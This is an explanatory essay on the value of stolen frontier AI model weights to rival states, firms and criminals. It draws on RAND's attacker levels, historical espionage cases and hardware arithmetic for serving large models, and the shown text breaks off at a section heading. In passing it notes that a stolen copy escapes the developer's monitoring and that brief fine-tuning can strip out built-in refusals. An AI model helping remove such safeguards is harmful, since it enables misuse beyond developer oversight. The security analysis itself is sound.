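# What rival states, firms and criminals could do with stolen AI model weights

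## What a file of model weights contains and what it leaves out

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training, and they determine what the model can do. Developers store them as files. Some developers, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have published weights for anyone to download; these models are called open-weight models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access instead. Customers send text and get text back without receiving the file. Anyone who copied the file could run the model without going through the company, if they had the means to run it. Much of the writing on the subject deals with how to prevent copying. How useful a copy would be to a particular thief is a separate question, and the answer is very different for a state laboratory with its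 own data centres than for a criminal group of ten people.

### How a model comes to exist

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number. The language model turns each number into a long list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to choose the next one. The weights are the fixed numbers used in these calculations. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference.

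Training sets the weights, which start out random. The developer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that came next, and works out which small change to each weight would have made the prediction better. An algorithm called an optimizer then adjusts all the weights at once. The process runs through trillions of tokens on thousands of accelerators, the chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs. The result is a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, reason, use tools and refuse some requests.

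A hypothetical frontier model with 2 trillion weights, or parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up 4 terabytes, which fits on a hard drive from an ordinary shop. If the model were a mixture of experts, it would use only some of its parameters to compute each token, say 60 billion, or 3 per cent. The file would still have to hold all 2 trillion, because the model uses different parameters for different tokens.

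### Why a thief would go for the weights

The standard account of the danger is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND (2024) that drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It argues that producing a frontier model's weights takes computing power, training data and many improvements to the algorithms, and that anyone who copies the finished weights gets the result of that spending without needing any of these. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Sella Nevo, who led the study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a thief would save at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more, since such figures leave out talent and infrastructure.

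Model weights can leave out a great deal. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its DeepSeek-V3 model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, notes that this figure excluded earlier research and trial runs, and cites analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. That hardware served other models too, so the difference between the two figures is not the true cost of V3. Still, the cost of one successful run is clearly a poor measure of what it takes to reach that run.

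RAND compared these sums with the cost of inference, which it put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At about four tokens for every three words, a thousand words would cost less than about two thirds of a cent. The report names only two prerequisites for abusing stolen weights: computing power for inference and knowledge of the model's architecture, meaning the structure of the calculation that uses the weights. Nevo added some understanding of machine learning and called all of it "fairly small potatoes" compared with making the weights oneself.

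A thief also escapes the developer's controls. A company that sells access to a model can watch for dangerous requests and close accounts, but it can't do either with a copy on someone else's machines. Post-training builds refusals into the weights, so a stolen copy still has them, but Nevo regards them as little protection because a short round of further training can remove them.

Nevo told Rodriguez that whether the next generation of models would soon make a stolen one worthless depends on what the stolen model is for. In a race between countries, it loses value as better models appear, though it might still bring years of advantage. But a model that can help someone do something terrible, Nevo said, remains just as dangerous when a better one exists elsewhere. The money a thief saves by not having to train a model does shrink with time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the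 computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a model that took $200 million of computing to train could be matched two years later for $25 million.

### What is missing from the file

A weights file is a long list of arrays, or tables of numbers, rather than a program. Each array has a size and usually a name. The file leaves out several other things used to turn those arrays into a working product or to develop the next model.

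| Missing item | What it does | Can a skilled person infer it from the arrays? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture code | Defines the calculations and their order | Mostly, if the design is conventional; novel parts may resist |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into token numbers and back | The number of tokens, but not which piece of text each one stands for |
| Serving software | Runs the model for many requests at once on a set of chips | No, though public software handles common designs |
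| Agent tools | Let the model search, run code and carry out long tasks | No |
| Training data | Supplied the text and exercises the model learned from | No, apart from passages the model can recite |
| Optimizer state | Guides the next adjustment of each weight during training | No |
| Training recipe | Sets the mixture of data, the stages and the methods of reward | Traces at most |

The arrays reveal much of the model's architecture. If the first array has 200,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the model probably has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and represents each with 10,000 numbers. A group of array names that recurs 80 times suggests 80 layers. The number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model is visible in the same way. The arrays don't record choices that involve no learned numbers, such as how many experts work on each token or which activation function the model uses (a simple formula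 applied to values inside each layer).

It is unclear how much trouble a thief would have without a description of the model's architecture, and opinions differ. RAND wrote that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, while Nevo said that "you can't always fully infer that". In an online forum thread, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one contributor expected that a thief could try the standard activation functions in turn and keep whichever scored best, provided the model used the same one throughout. The contributor doubted that trial and error could recover a whole frontier design. Another guessed that rebuilding could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years. That range is close to useless as an estimate, but it is wide for a sensible reason, since the work depends on how many unpublished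 novelties the design contains. This second contributor also recalled that Gemma, a family of open-weight models from Google, took a fair amount of effort to get working properly even for people who started with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation.

A thief may not have to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND judged the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is a far smaller piece of information and many more employees need to know it. Any machine that serves the model also needs the code and the tokenizer, so an intruder who can copy terabytes of weights from that machine can probably copy those few megabytes as well.

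Running the model does not require the training data, the training recipe or the optimizer state. Losing the optimizer state is at most an inconvenience. Common optimizers keep two running averages for every weight, which at four bytes each would take up 16 terabytes for the 2-trillion-parameter model, but anyone who resumes training can build new averages from scratch. Losing the data and the recipe matters more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, but that most of the know-how is in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. They describe this know-how as the capacity to build frontier AI, whereas a weights file lets its holder use one particular model.

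### RAND's five levels of attacker

RAND graded possible thefts on a scale of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. In condensed form, the definitions run as follows.

| Level | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
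| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion |

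Attackers at the upper levels also start with more infrastructure and access. An OC1 attacker has no hacking infrastructure, an OC3 syndicate has a good deal, and an OC5 operation can use access that a state has built up over decades. The levels describe operations rather than organisations. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of their efforts reach OC5.

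The scale works well for deciding how strong a company's defences must be. It ranks actors by their ability to steal, but people easily mistake it for a ranking of how much harm or profit would follow. A disgruntled researcher at an AI company belongs to OC3 because of their access, but may own no computer more powerful than a laptop. A rival AI firm with tens of thousands of accelerators and no hackers would rank near the bottom, although few organisations could do more with the file.

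*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which concerns the misuse of open-weight models, comes somewhat closer to measuring the ability to use weights, because one of its scales grades actors by money. It puts the cost of buying a dedicated GPU cluster for fine-tuning at $50,000 to $1 million, large-scale malicious fine-tuning at $1 million to $10 million, and training a frontier model from scratch at more than $10 million. Comparing these figures with RAND's shows that a gang could spend its whole OC3 budget on the break-in and have nothing left for chips. It could still try to sell the file, a possibility that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues raise for stolen training methods and that applies equally to weights. The thief and the eventual user may therefore rank at opposite ends of either scale.

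### The public record of thefts

Very few leaks or thefts of model weights have been confirmed. In 2024 RAND counted one leak of a leading model, arguably two. Someone put the weights of Meta's first Llama model online in 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. The Llama leak was hardly a theft, because Meta was already giving the weights to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely", in Nevo's words, and planned to release them openly. As far as Nevo knew, one person who already had the file published it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

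News from 2026 has not clearly changed that. One case comes close. In October, intruders at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The incomplete models belonged to customers and fell short of a finished frontier model. American security agencies have accused six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), but distillation trains one model on the outputs of another and requires no copy of the weights. Prosecutors have also pursued engineers over trade secrets, including a former Google employee whose conviction a judge upheld, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer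 Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

As of December 2026, none of the well-known cases is a confirmed theft of a complete frontier model from its developer. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. RAND's report says that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that discovered a theft would also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Evidence about what thieves might do with weights therefore has to come mostly from related cases, such as how people have used open-weight models.

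### What a thief still needs

A thief who steals a frontier model's weights has to assemble the whole system for running the model before it produces any output. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore draw too sharp a contrast when they write that the weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", while stolen methods are worth only what the thief's own chips, data and engineers can make of them. A price such as half a cent per thousand tokens doesn't reflect the thief's costs, because it is what a customer pays a company whose machines are already running and whose costs are spread over many users.

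A thief therefore needs chips, serving skill, sometimes training skill, and a need that existing models do not already meet. The chips must have enough fast memory between them to hold the model and run it at a useful speed. Serving skill keeps the model running reliably across those chips, and the job takes more of it the further the model's design departs from public ones. The thief needs training skill only to adapt the model or keep it from falling behind. Anyone can download a capable open-weight model or pay for access to a better one, so a thief whose plans need no more than that gains very little from the theft.

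## Absorptive capacity, and the record of other stolen technology

How much a thief can do with a stolen model depends on what the thief already has. Economists and historians have studied the same dependence in older technologies, where the evidence is better because many of the thefts came to light and their results are decades old. Their main concept is absorptive capacity, which Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends.

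### Why a firm's own research matters

Cohen and Levinthal argued that this ability comes mostly from what a firm already knows about related subjects. They drew on research on learning, including an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Firms learn in a similar way, they argued, and build up prior knowledge largely through their own research and development (R&D). R&D produces new results, and it also keeps the firm's staff able to understand and use what others discover. A firm that closed its laboratory and relied on copying competitors would save the cost of research, but it would gradually lose the ability to copy.

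Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could buy absorptive capacity by hiring experts or consultants, because much of the necessary knowledge concerns the firm's own routines and problems, which newcomers take time to learn. An expert who follows outside research is also of little use if colleagues can't understand the expert's reports. In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing in absorptive capacity may never catch up, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. It no longer notices which developments matter, and catching up costs more the longer it waits.

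Their evidence is indirect because they did not measure absorptive capacity itself. They reasoned that if absorptive capacity matters, firms should spend more on R&D where there is more outside knowledge to learn and where learning it is harder, and they tested whether spending followed that pattern. In a limiting case of their model that bears on stolen weights, anyone can use outside knowledge without special expertise, and a firm's own research makes no difference to how well it can use that knowledge.

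Zahra and George (2002), in a review also titled *Absorptive Capacity*, divided the concept into potential and realised capacity. Potential capacity covers acquiring outside knowledge and understanding it. Realised capacity covers combining that knowledge with what the firm already does and exploiting the result. Jimenez-Barrionuevo, Garcia-Morales and Molina (2011), in *Validation of an Instrument to Measure Absorptive Capacity*, point out that a firm may acquire knowledge and never exploit it. An intelligence service that copied a frontier model, got it running and worked out its design would show a good deal of potential capacity. But the theft would produce almost nothing if no ministry or laboratory changed how it worked in order to use the model.

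### Assets, tacit knowledge and adoption

An actor with all the necessary knowledge may still lack the means to profit from it. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece called those means complementary assets: factories, distribution, service and whatever else turns an invention into income. His examples include the British company EMI, which brought the first CT scanner to market and then lost the business to firms such as General Electric that were better placed to sell and service medical equipment. For stolen weights, the complementary assets include accelerators, electricity, data and customers. A university group may have excellent researchers but far too few accelerators. A cloud company with enough accelerators may employ few people who could train a model.

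Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can't fully write down and that they pass on mainly by working together. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that so much of nuclear weapons design is tacit that the world could partly lose the ability to do it if designers stopped practising. Unlike tacitness, absorptive capacity is a property of the recipient rather than of the knowledge. When more of a technology is tacit, a thief learns less from documents and has to rediscover more.

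Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) deals with a later stage, when armed forces try to adopt an innovation. Horowitz argues that their success depends on how much the innovation costs and how much the organisation has to change to use it. By the 1940s every navy could see what aircraft carriers did, but few could afford them, and a navy that bought one still had to learn a new way of fighting. An army with a stolen model would face a similar organisational problem if its commanders did not trust the output or had no way to act on it.

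### What East Germany gained from spying

The most detailed measurement of what a thief gains from stolen technology is in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), which uses the records of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. The Stasi's foreign intelligence arm ran thousands of informants in the West. Spying was one way around Western restrictions on exporting advanced technology to the communist bloc.

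Glitz and Meyersson's 2016 draft describes the data most fully. The Stasi's database, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that arrived between 1968 and 1989, each with a date, a code-named source and, usually, keywords. Half of the 2,453 informants delivered six items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington delivered 5,344. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign items to 16 industrial sectors. Of the roughly 152,000 items they could place, about 99,000 concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

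They measured productivity as total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. For each sector they calculated how far West German TFP exceeded East German TFP, and then asked whether this gap shrank after a larger inflow of stolen information. In simplified form, their equation is:

change in TFP gap over the next three years = ρ × (items received over the past three years ÷ sector output) + η × patent gap − θ × current TFP gap + sector effect + year effect + error

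The patent gap stands in for differences in ordinary research. The sector effect removes any steady tendency of a sector to catch up or fall behind, and the year effect removes shocks that hit all sectors at once. The estimate of ρ therefore depends on whether a sector caught up faster than usual after receiving an unusually large number of items.

Stolen information did narrow the productivity gap between West and East Germany. In the 2016 draft, the coefficient on the inflow of information, ρ, is −0.047, with the gap in logarithms. An increase of one standard deviation in the inflow, or 1.4 items per million euros of output, was associated with a narrowing of the gap by about 6.6 percentage points over three years. The published article concludes that the ratio of East German to West German TFP would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without the espionage. East German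 productivity was then roughly 35 per cent of the West German level, so by this estimate it would have been roughly 30 per cent without the two decades of spying. A later draft values the gain in 1988 at about 7.3 billion Deutsche marks, far more than the foreign intelligence arm's yearly operating budget, which was in the tens of millions.

If the Stasi sent more informants into industries that it expected to catch up anyway, the equation would overstate the effect of espionage. To check for this, Glitz and Meyersson re-estimated the effect in two ways, first using only the inflow of information they could predict from informants already in place in 1970, and then using the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting. Both estimates were larger than the main one, though the differences were not statistically significant. They also looked at 18 other developed countries,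 which received none of the Stasi's information, and found no similar catching up in the sectors that the Stasi had targeted.

The benefit was greatest in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level. The 2016 draft gives separate estimates for four equal groups, sorted by the size of the initial gap.

| Initial productivity gap | Estimated effect of espionage on the gap (ρ) |
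|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | −0.368 |
| Second smallest | −0.125 |
| Second largest | −0.061 |
| Largest quarter | −0.030 (indistinguishable from zero) |

On these estimates, the same inflow of information had about twelve times as much effect where the gap was smallest as where it was largest. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that East German engineers were most likely to succeed in using Western knowledge in fields where they were already close to the West's level. Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts this pattern, but earlier studies of ordinary R&D found larger returns in industries that were further behind.

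The few items that Stasi evaluators graded "very valuable" had by far the largest estimated effect. The evaluators graded much of the incoming material from 1980, and gave this top mark to only 2.8 per cent of what they graded. Glitz and Meyersson detected no effect from the large volume of average material. The grades were an imperfect guide, since material marked as low in value also showed some effect.

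Espionage also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. In the 2016 draft, a larger inflow of stolen information in a sector predicted fewer East German patent applications over the following three years. This finding deserves less confidence than the main result, because the published article's abstract no longer mentions it and patents are a rough proxy for research. Meyersson still took it seriously, and in comments reproduced by OODA Loop, a security news site, he called espionage a way to keep up and "not a strategy to become a world leader". If he is right, a country that relies on theft weakens the research base it needs to use what it steals.

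The study's design limits what it can show about AI. It averages over thousands of small thefts, so it can't show the value of a single very large one, such as the theft of a frontier model, which the Stasi would surely have given its top grade. It uses industry-level data, so it can't trace a stolen document to a product. It also doesn't measure absorptive capacity directly, and industries close to the West German level may have gained more simply because the stolen information suited the machines they already had. Finally, East Germany was a planned economy under embargo whose firms hardly competed with West German ones, so its experience is weak evidence of what happens when thief and victim sell in the same market.

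Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly disclosed incidents of espionage against American firms. China was the beneficiary in 80 per cent of them. The victims' revenue and R&D spending fell by about 40 per cent within five years, but there was no similar fall at firms where the attempt failed. American exports in the targeted sectors fell by 60 per cent over a decade, yet Chinese exports showed no net gain.

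Espionage alone is unlikely to explain the 60 per cent figure, because a sector contains many firms with no known thefts. Exports are also a narrow measure of benefit, since a Chinese company might use stolen technology to serve customers at home. But the comparison suggests that a victim's losses are a poor guide to what the thief gained.

### Copies that worked and copies that failed

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. The Soviet Union kept them, and Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to produce a copy. It first flew in 1947 as the Tu-4, and Soviet factories built more than 800. Tupolev's engineers had complete aircraft to take apart, but they had to make every part from Soviet materials. Even the aluminium sheet was a problem, because Soviet mills rolled it in metric thicknesses that did not match the American ones. The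 project could succeed because the country already had a large aircraft industry, including an engine bureau that had started out building an American engine under licence in the 1930s.

East Germany did well at first with computers. By 1970 its engineers had acquired and reverse engineered more than a dozen Western machines, including the IBM 360, a leading mainframe of the 1960s. By 1973 the Dresden firm Robotron was producing 80 to 100 computers a year, according to the historian Kristie Macrakis, whom Glitz and Meyersson cite. Copying IBM was attractive partly because a compatible machine could run software written for IBM's machines. That software is probably the closest historical parallel to stolen weights, because nobody had to rebuild it to use it on a compatible machine.

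East Germany did worse with memory chips. Its leaders decided in the 1970s to make the country a world leader in computing, and they put a great deal of money and spying into the attempt. Macrakis told an interviewer, in the same article that OODA Loop reproduced, that industrial espionage stalled in the late 1970s and 1980s, when the country turned to advanced computing and tried to make its own advanced memory chip. A chip's design contains little information about how to manufacture it in quantity with few defects, and by the time a copier has learned how, the leading firms have usually moved to the next generation. Macrakis also argues that the secrecy of spying clashed with the openness that research needs.

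Glitz and Meyersson's simulations suggest that espionage kept East Germany from falling much further behind West Germany in computing and electronics, though it did not close the gap. West German productivity in these industries went from about 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to about 5.2 times in 1989. They estimate that without espionage it would have reached between 6.6 and 7 times.

### Why advanced weapons became harder to copy

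Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that states can no longer quickly copy the best weapons, as they could in an earlier age. In 1905 the Japanese navy still sailed mostly British-built warships, but by 1912–13 Japan had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Gilli and Gilli argue that imitation is worthwhile only if the imitator can easily acquire what it needs to use foreign designs and the know-how behind those designs spreads easily. They think growing complexity has made both conditions harder to meet. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew from 1,000 lines in the American F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015.

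One difficulty is precision. Soviet spies obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but making them took computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any that Soviet industry could build. The Soviet Union later bought suitable machines illegally from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm. Three loose screws protruding less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's low visibility to radar. Few civilian factories work to such standards, so a strong commercial industry helps an imitator much less than it did in 1910. The other difficulty is tacit knowledge. Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Engineers settle many design choices by testing and judgement, and a stolen drawing records the choices without the reasons for them.

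Gilli and Gilli's main modern case is China's attempt to match the American F-22 fighter, which they judge to have been a struggle despite heavy use of cyber espionage. Other accounts give copying more credit. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to a strategy of absorbing foreign technology, though it lists the difficulty of copying advanced systems among the strategy's limits. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony from 2014 to a commission of the US Congress, attributes better Chinese weapons to improved domestic manufacturing and access to foreign technology, partly through espionage. Both accounts fit Gilli and Gilli's mechanism, since China could use more of what it took as its own factories improved, but they cast doubt on how long the difficulty lasts. Gilli and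 Gilli's case study ends in 2018, and The National Interest's *China's New Sixth-Generation Fighter Jet Matters* describes Chinese avionics as behind those of the F-22 and F-35 but comparable.

### How much of this applies to weights

A thief who steals model weights gets a finished product rather than a blueprint that they still have to build from. A digital copy is identical to the original, so with the right software a stolen model will give output of the same quality in Pyongyang as in San Francisco. Most of the difficulties that Gilli and Gilli describe arise in turning a design into a finished product, which the developer has already done by the time the weights are stolen. This also removes much of the problem of tacit knowledge, because the developer's researchers needed experience and judgement to train the model, but a user can benefit from that judgement without understanding it.

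Using stolen weights is close to the limiting case in Cohen and Levinthal's model of absorptive capacity, in which outside knowledge requires no expertise to exploit. Whoever has the weights still needs to supply any missing code and keep the AI model running across many chips. But those tasks are much narrower than designing and training a model, and people who have never trained a frontier model do them every day with open-weight models.

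A frontier model is useless without accelerators, just as the propeller data was useless without milling machines. But accelerators are much less specialised than the tools of stealth manufacture, and chips that serve one large language model can usually serve another. This is more like the early twentieth century, when car makers could draw on skills and machines from the bicycle and sewing machine trades. A country that builds data centres for its own AI companies also acquires most of the equipment it would need to run a stolen model. The Toshiba purchase shows that an actor that lacks only the machines may need just one shipment to use what it has stolen.

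Tacit knowledge becomes important again once the thief wants to change the model or build its successor, because the weights contain little of the developer's know-how. A laboratory that has trained large models can guess much of what is missing, but others would have to learn it by trial and error on expensive hardware. As in the East German case, actors already near the frontier would probably gain the most.

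The pattern may reverse when the thief only wants to run the model. A laboratory whose own model is nearly as good gains little from running a stolen one. A country with many chips and no good model of its own could gain more, although it can already download open-weight models, which reduces the difference. The East German figures can't show whether this is true, because almost everything the Stasi collected was useless until an engineer had worked on it.

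A stolen AI model takes less work to absorb than a stolen fighter design, but delay hurts the thief more than it hurt most earlier thieves. The Soviet copy of the B-29 flew about two years after Stalin ordered it, and it was still a valuable aircraft. AI models lose their lead faster. At the pace of improvement that RAND reported, if a thief takes sixteen months to get a model working, others can by then train an equally good one with a quarter of the original computing power.

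Unlike the technology in the older cases, such as the captured bombers Tupolev's engineers studied, a language model can help the people setting it up. It can write code, interpret error messages and explain technical papers, so a thief who gets a stolen model running slowly could use it to help get it running well. How much this adds depends on what help the thief already had access to, since an open-weight or rented model can do much of the same work.

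### Putting a value on a theft

A rough working definition makes it possible to compare one thief with another:

value of a theft = gain over alternatives × scale × duration

Gain over alternatives is how much the stolen model adds, per task attempted, over the best model the thief could already use without stealing it. Scale is the number of tasks the thief can run per day. Duration is the number of days from when the thief gets the model working until an equally good one is available without theft. Any time the thief spends getting the model to work therefore shortens the duration.

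Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stolen model completes 60 of every 100 tasks a thief cares about, and the best alternative completes 50. The gain is 10 tasks per 100 attempts. A state laboratory that attempts a million tasks a day for 200 days completes 20 million more than it would have with the alternative. A gang with the same model but hardware for only 1,000 attempts a day completes 20,000 more. If the laboratory needs 150 of the 200 days to get the model running, its gain falls to 5 million tasks. If someone releases an open-weight model that completes 58 tasks in 100, both thieves lose four fifths of their gain from that day on.

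The product has no separate terms for absorptive capacity and complementary assets because they affect the other terms. For example, more chips increase the scale, and better engineers bring forward the first day of use.

The product is badly misleading when one use is enough, because multiplying by scale would give one of the most harmful kinds of theft a value close to zero. Someone who wants help with a single catastrophic attack does not need a million tasks a day and might manage with a machine that runs the model very slowly for a few weeks. Duration hardly matters either because, as Sella Nevo argued, such a model is no less dangerous once a better one exists elsewhere. The value of the theft then depends on whether the stolen model can provide some crucial help that the thief could not get from any other model.

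Treating the gain as a fixed amount per task is also misleading in less extreme cases. A million attempts are no more useful than one if a model can never break into a certain well-defended network, but if it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the thief can tolerate that many failures, success depends almost entirely on how many attempts the thief can run. A small difference in ability can also be very valuable if it is enough for the model to start completing a long task from beginning to end.

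The three factors also affect one another. A laboratory with plenty of chips can use a stolen model to produce training data for its own next model, or study the weights for methods worth copying, and either benefit may outlast the stolen model's lead. Simply multiplying the factors omits these benefits and so undervalues theft by the most capable actors. It could also overvalue such a theft if the laboratory cut back its own research, as the patent figures suggest East Germany did. It also counts only the thief's gain, and the developer could lose far more than that, as the American firms in Kao and Tadepalli's data seem to have done.

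## How much hardware it takes to run a stolen model

The frontier model in the earlier example has 2 trillion parameters and uses 60 billion of them for each token. An accelerator calculates with numbers from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that sits beside the processor. To generate text at a useful speed, a group of accelerators must hold the whole model in their combined HBM. Reading the parameters from disk would be far too slow, because a disk that delivers 7 gigabytes a second would need about 17 seconds to supply those used for a single token.

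### Fitting the model into memory

The memory a thief needs has three parts:

memory = total parameters × bytes per parameter + cache for active conversations + working space

Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, which shrinks the weights but reduces the model's quality somewhat. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which it can read at 4.8 terabytes a second. A server usually has eight H200s, for a total of 1,128 GB of HBM.

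| Bits per parameter | Weights of the example model | H200 servers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 TB | 4 |
| 8 | 2 TB | 2 |
| 4 | 1 TB | 1 |

Producing each new token requires intermediate results from every earlier token in the conversation. Serving software stores these results in the cache so that the chips don't have to calculate them again. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, calculates that an 8,000-token prompt takes up about 280 MB of cache in Kimi K2.6, a 1-trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One server would have 128 GB left after loading the example model's 4-bit weights. If half of that served as working space and the model had a similar cache, the rest would hold about 230 conversations of 8,000 tokens, or 14 of 128,000 tokens.

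The largest open-weight models of 2026 suggest that these assumptions are about right, but slightly generous.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Size of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion (4.9%) | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion (3.1%) | 865–893 GB |
| Example model at 4 bits | 2 trillion | 60 billion (3.0%) | 1,000 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion (3.7%) | 1,560 GB |

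*Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gives the parameter counts for Mistral's model, whose weights the company released in late October. Nvidia gives the counts for Kimi K3. Epoch AI cautions that closed frontier models may differ, since outsiders know little about their design.

Published "4-bit" files take up more than half a byte per parameter because developers keep some parts of the model at higher precision. DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up about 0.54 bytes per parameter and Kimi K3 about 0.56. At those ratios, the example model would need 1.08 to 1.11 TB. It would fit on an eight-chip server, but with only 14 to 47 GB of memory left for conversations, so a thief would want two servers.

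Deployment guides for the smaller DeepSeek model show how the remaining memory limits the length of conversations. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide from the makers of a popular open-source serving program, runs the model on eight H200s but caps each conversation at 800,000 tokens, below the model's limit of 1 million. The setup in Nvidia's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* runs out of memory much sooner, so it caps conversations at 86,016 tokens. The model's designers cut its cache to a tenth of its predecessor's for the longest conversations, so a stolen model with an older design could face much tighter limits.

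Kimi K3 does not fit on eight H200s. vLLM's *Kimi K3* calls for at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, and several servers for heavy traffic. Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. That is several times the number needed to hold the weights.

### The ceiling on speed

Serving software generates text in steps, and each step adds one token to every conversation in progress. The chips have to read parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them, about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per active parameter per token. They can do both at once, so whichever takes longer sets the pace. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts from this relation and builds it into a detailed theory of serving costs:

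time per step = the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × active parameters × conversations ÷ operations per second)

In a mixture of experts, a small component called a router chooses a few experts for each token in each layer. The choice isn't known in advance, so all the experts have to be in memory, even though the chips do arithmetic with only the chosen ones.

With one conversation, the chips also read only the chosen experts. With many, different tokens go to different experts, and soon the chips are reading nearly all of them in every step. If the router uses all experts equally often, Erdil shows that the expected share is:

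share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

Here b is the number of conversations and s is the number of experts divided by the number active for each token. If all of the example model's parameters are assumed to belong to experts, s is about 33. The chips then read 3 per cent of the model for one conversation, 26 per cent for ten, 78 per cent for fifty and almost all of it for two hundred.

Eight H200s can together read 38.4 TB a second. For a single conversation at 4 bits, they read 30 GB per token, so they could produce at most 1,280 tokens a second. To produce one token for each of 200 conversations of 8,000 tokens, they read the full 1,000 GB of weights plus 56 GB of cache. This takes 27.5 milliseconds, so they could produce about 7,300 tokens a second in total, or 36 for each conversation. Both rates are upper limits that assume perfect use of the memory and no delay when chips exchange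 results.

In the busier case, arithmetic takes about 3 of the 27.5 milliseconds, so the processors spend most of each step idle, waiting for memory. (H200s can't calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, so this assumes 16-bit arithmetic at a quadrillion operations a second per chip.) If we ignore the cache, reading and arithmetic would take equally long at about 1,700 conversations, and the server would then produce some 67,000 tokens a second, but one server has far too little memory for 1,700 caches.

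Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for a model that fits on far fewer, probably because a large group can hold one copy of the weights and still have terabytes of memory left for conversations. Each read of the weights then serves many conversations at once. This makes a mixture-of-experts model cheap to run for an operator with many chips and many requests, but someone with a single server still needs enough memory for a huge model and gets little of the saving.

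### What real servers achieve

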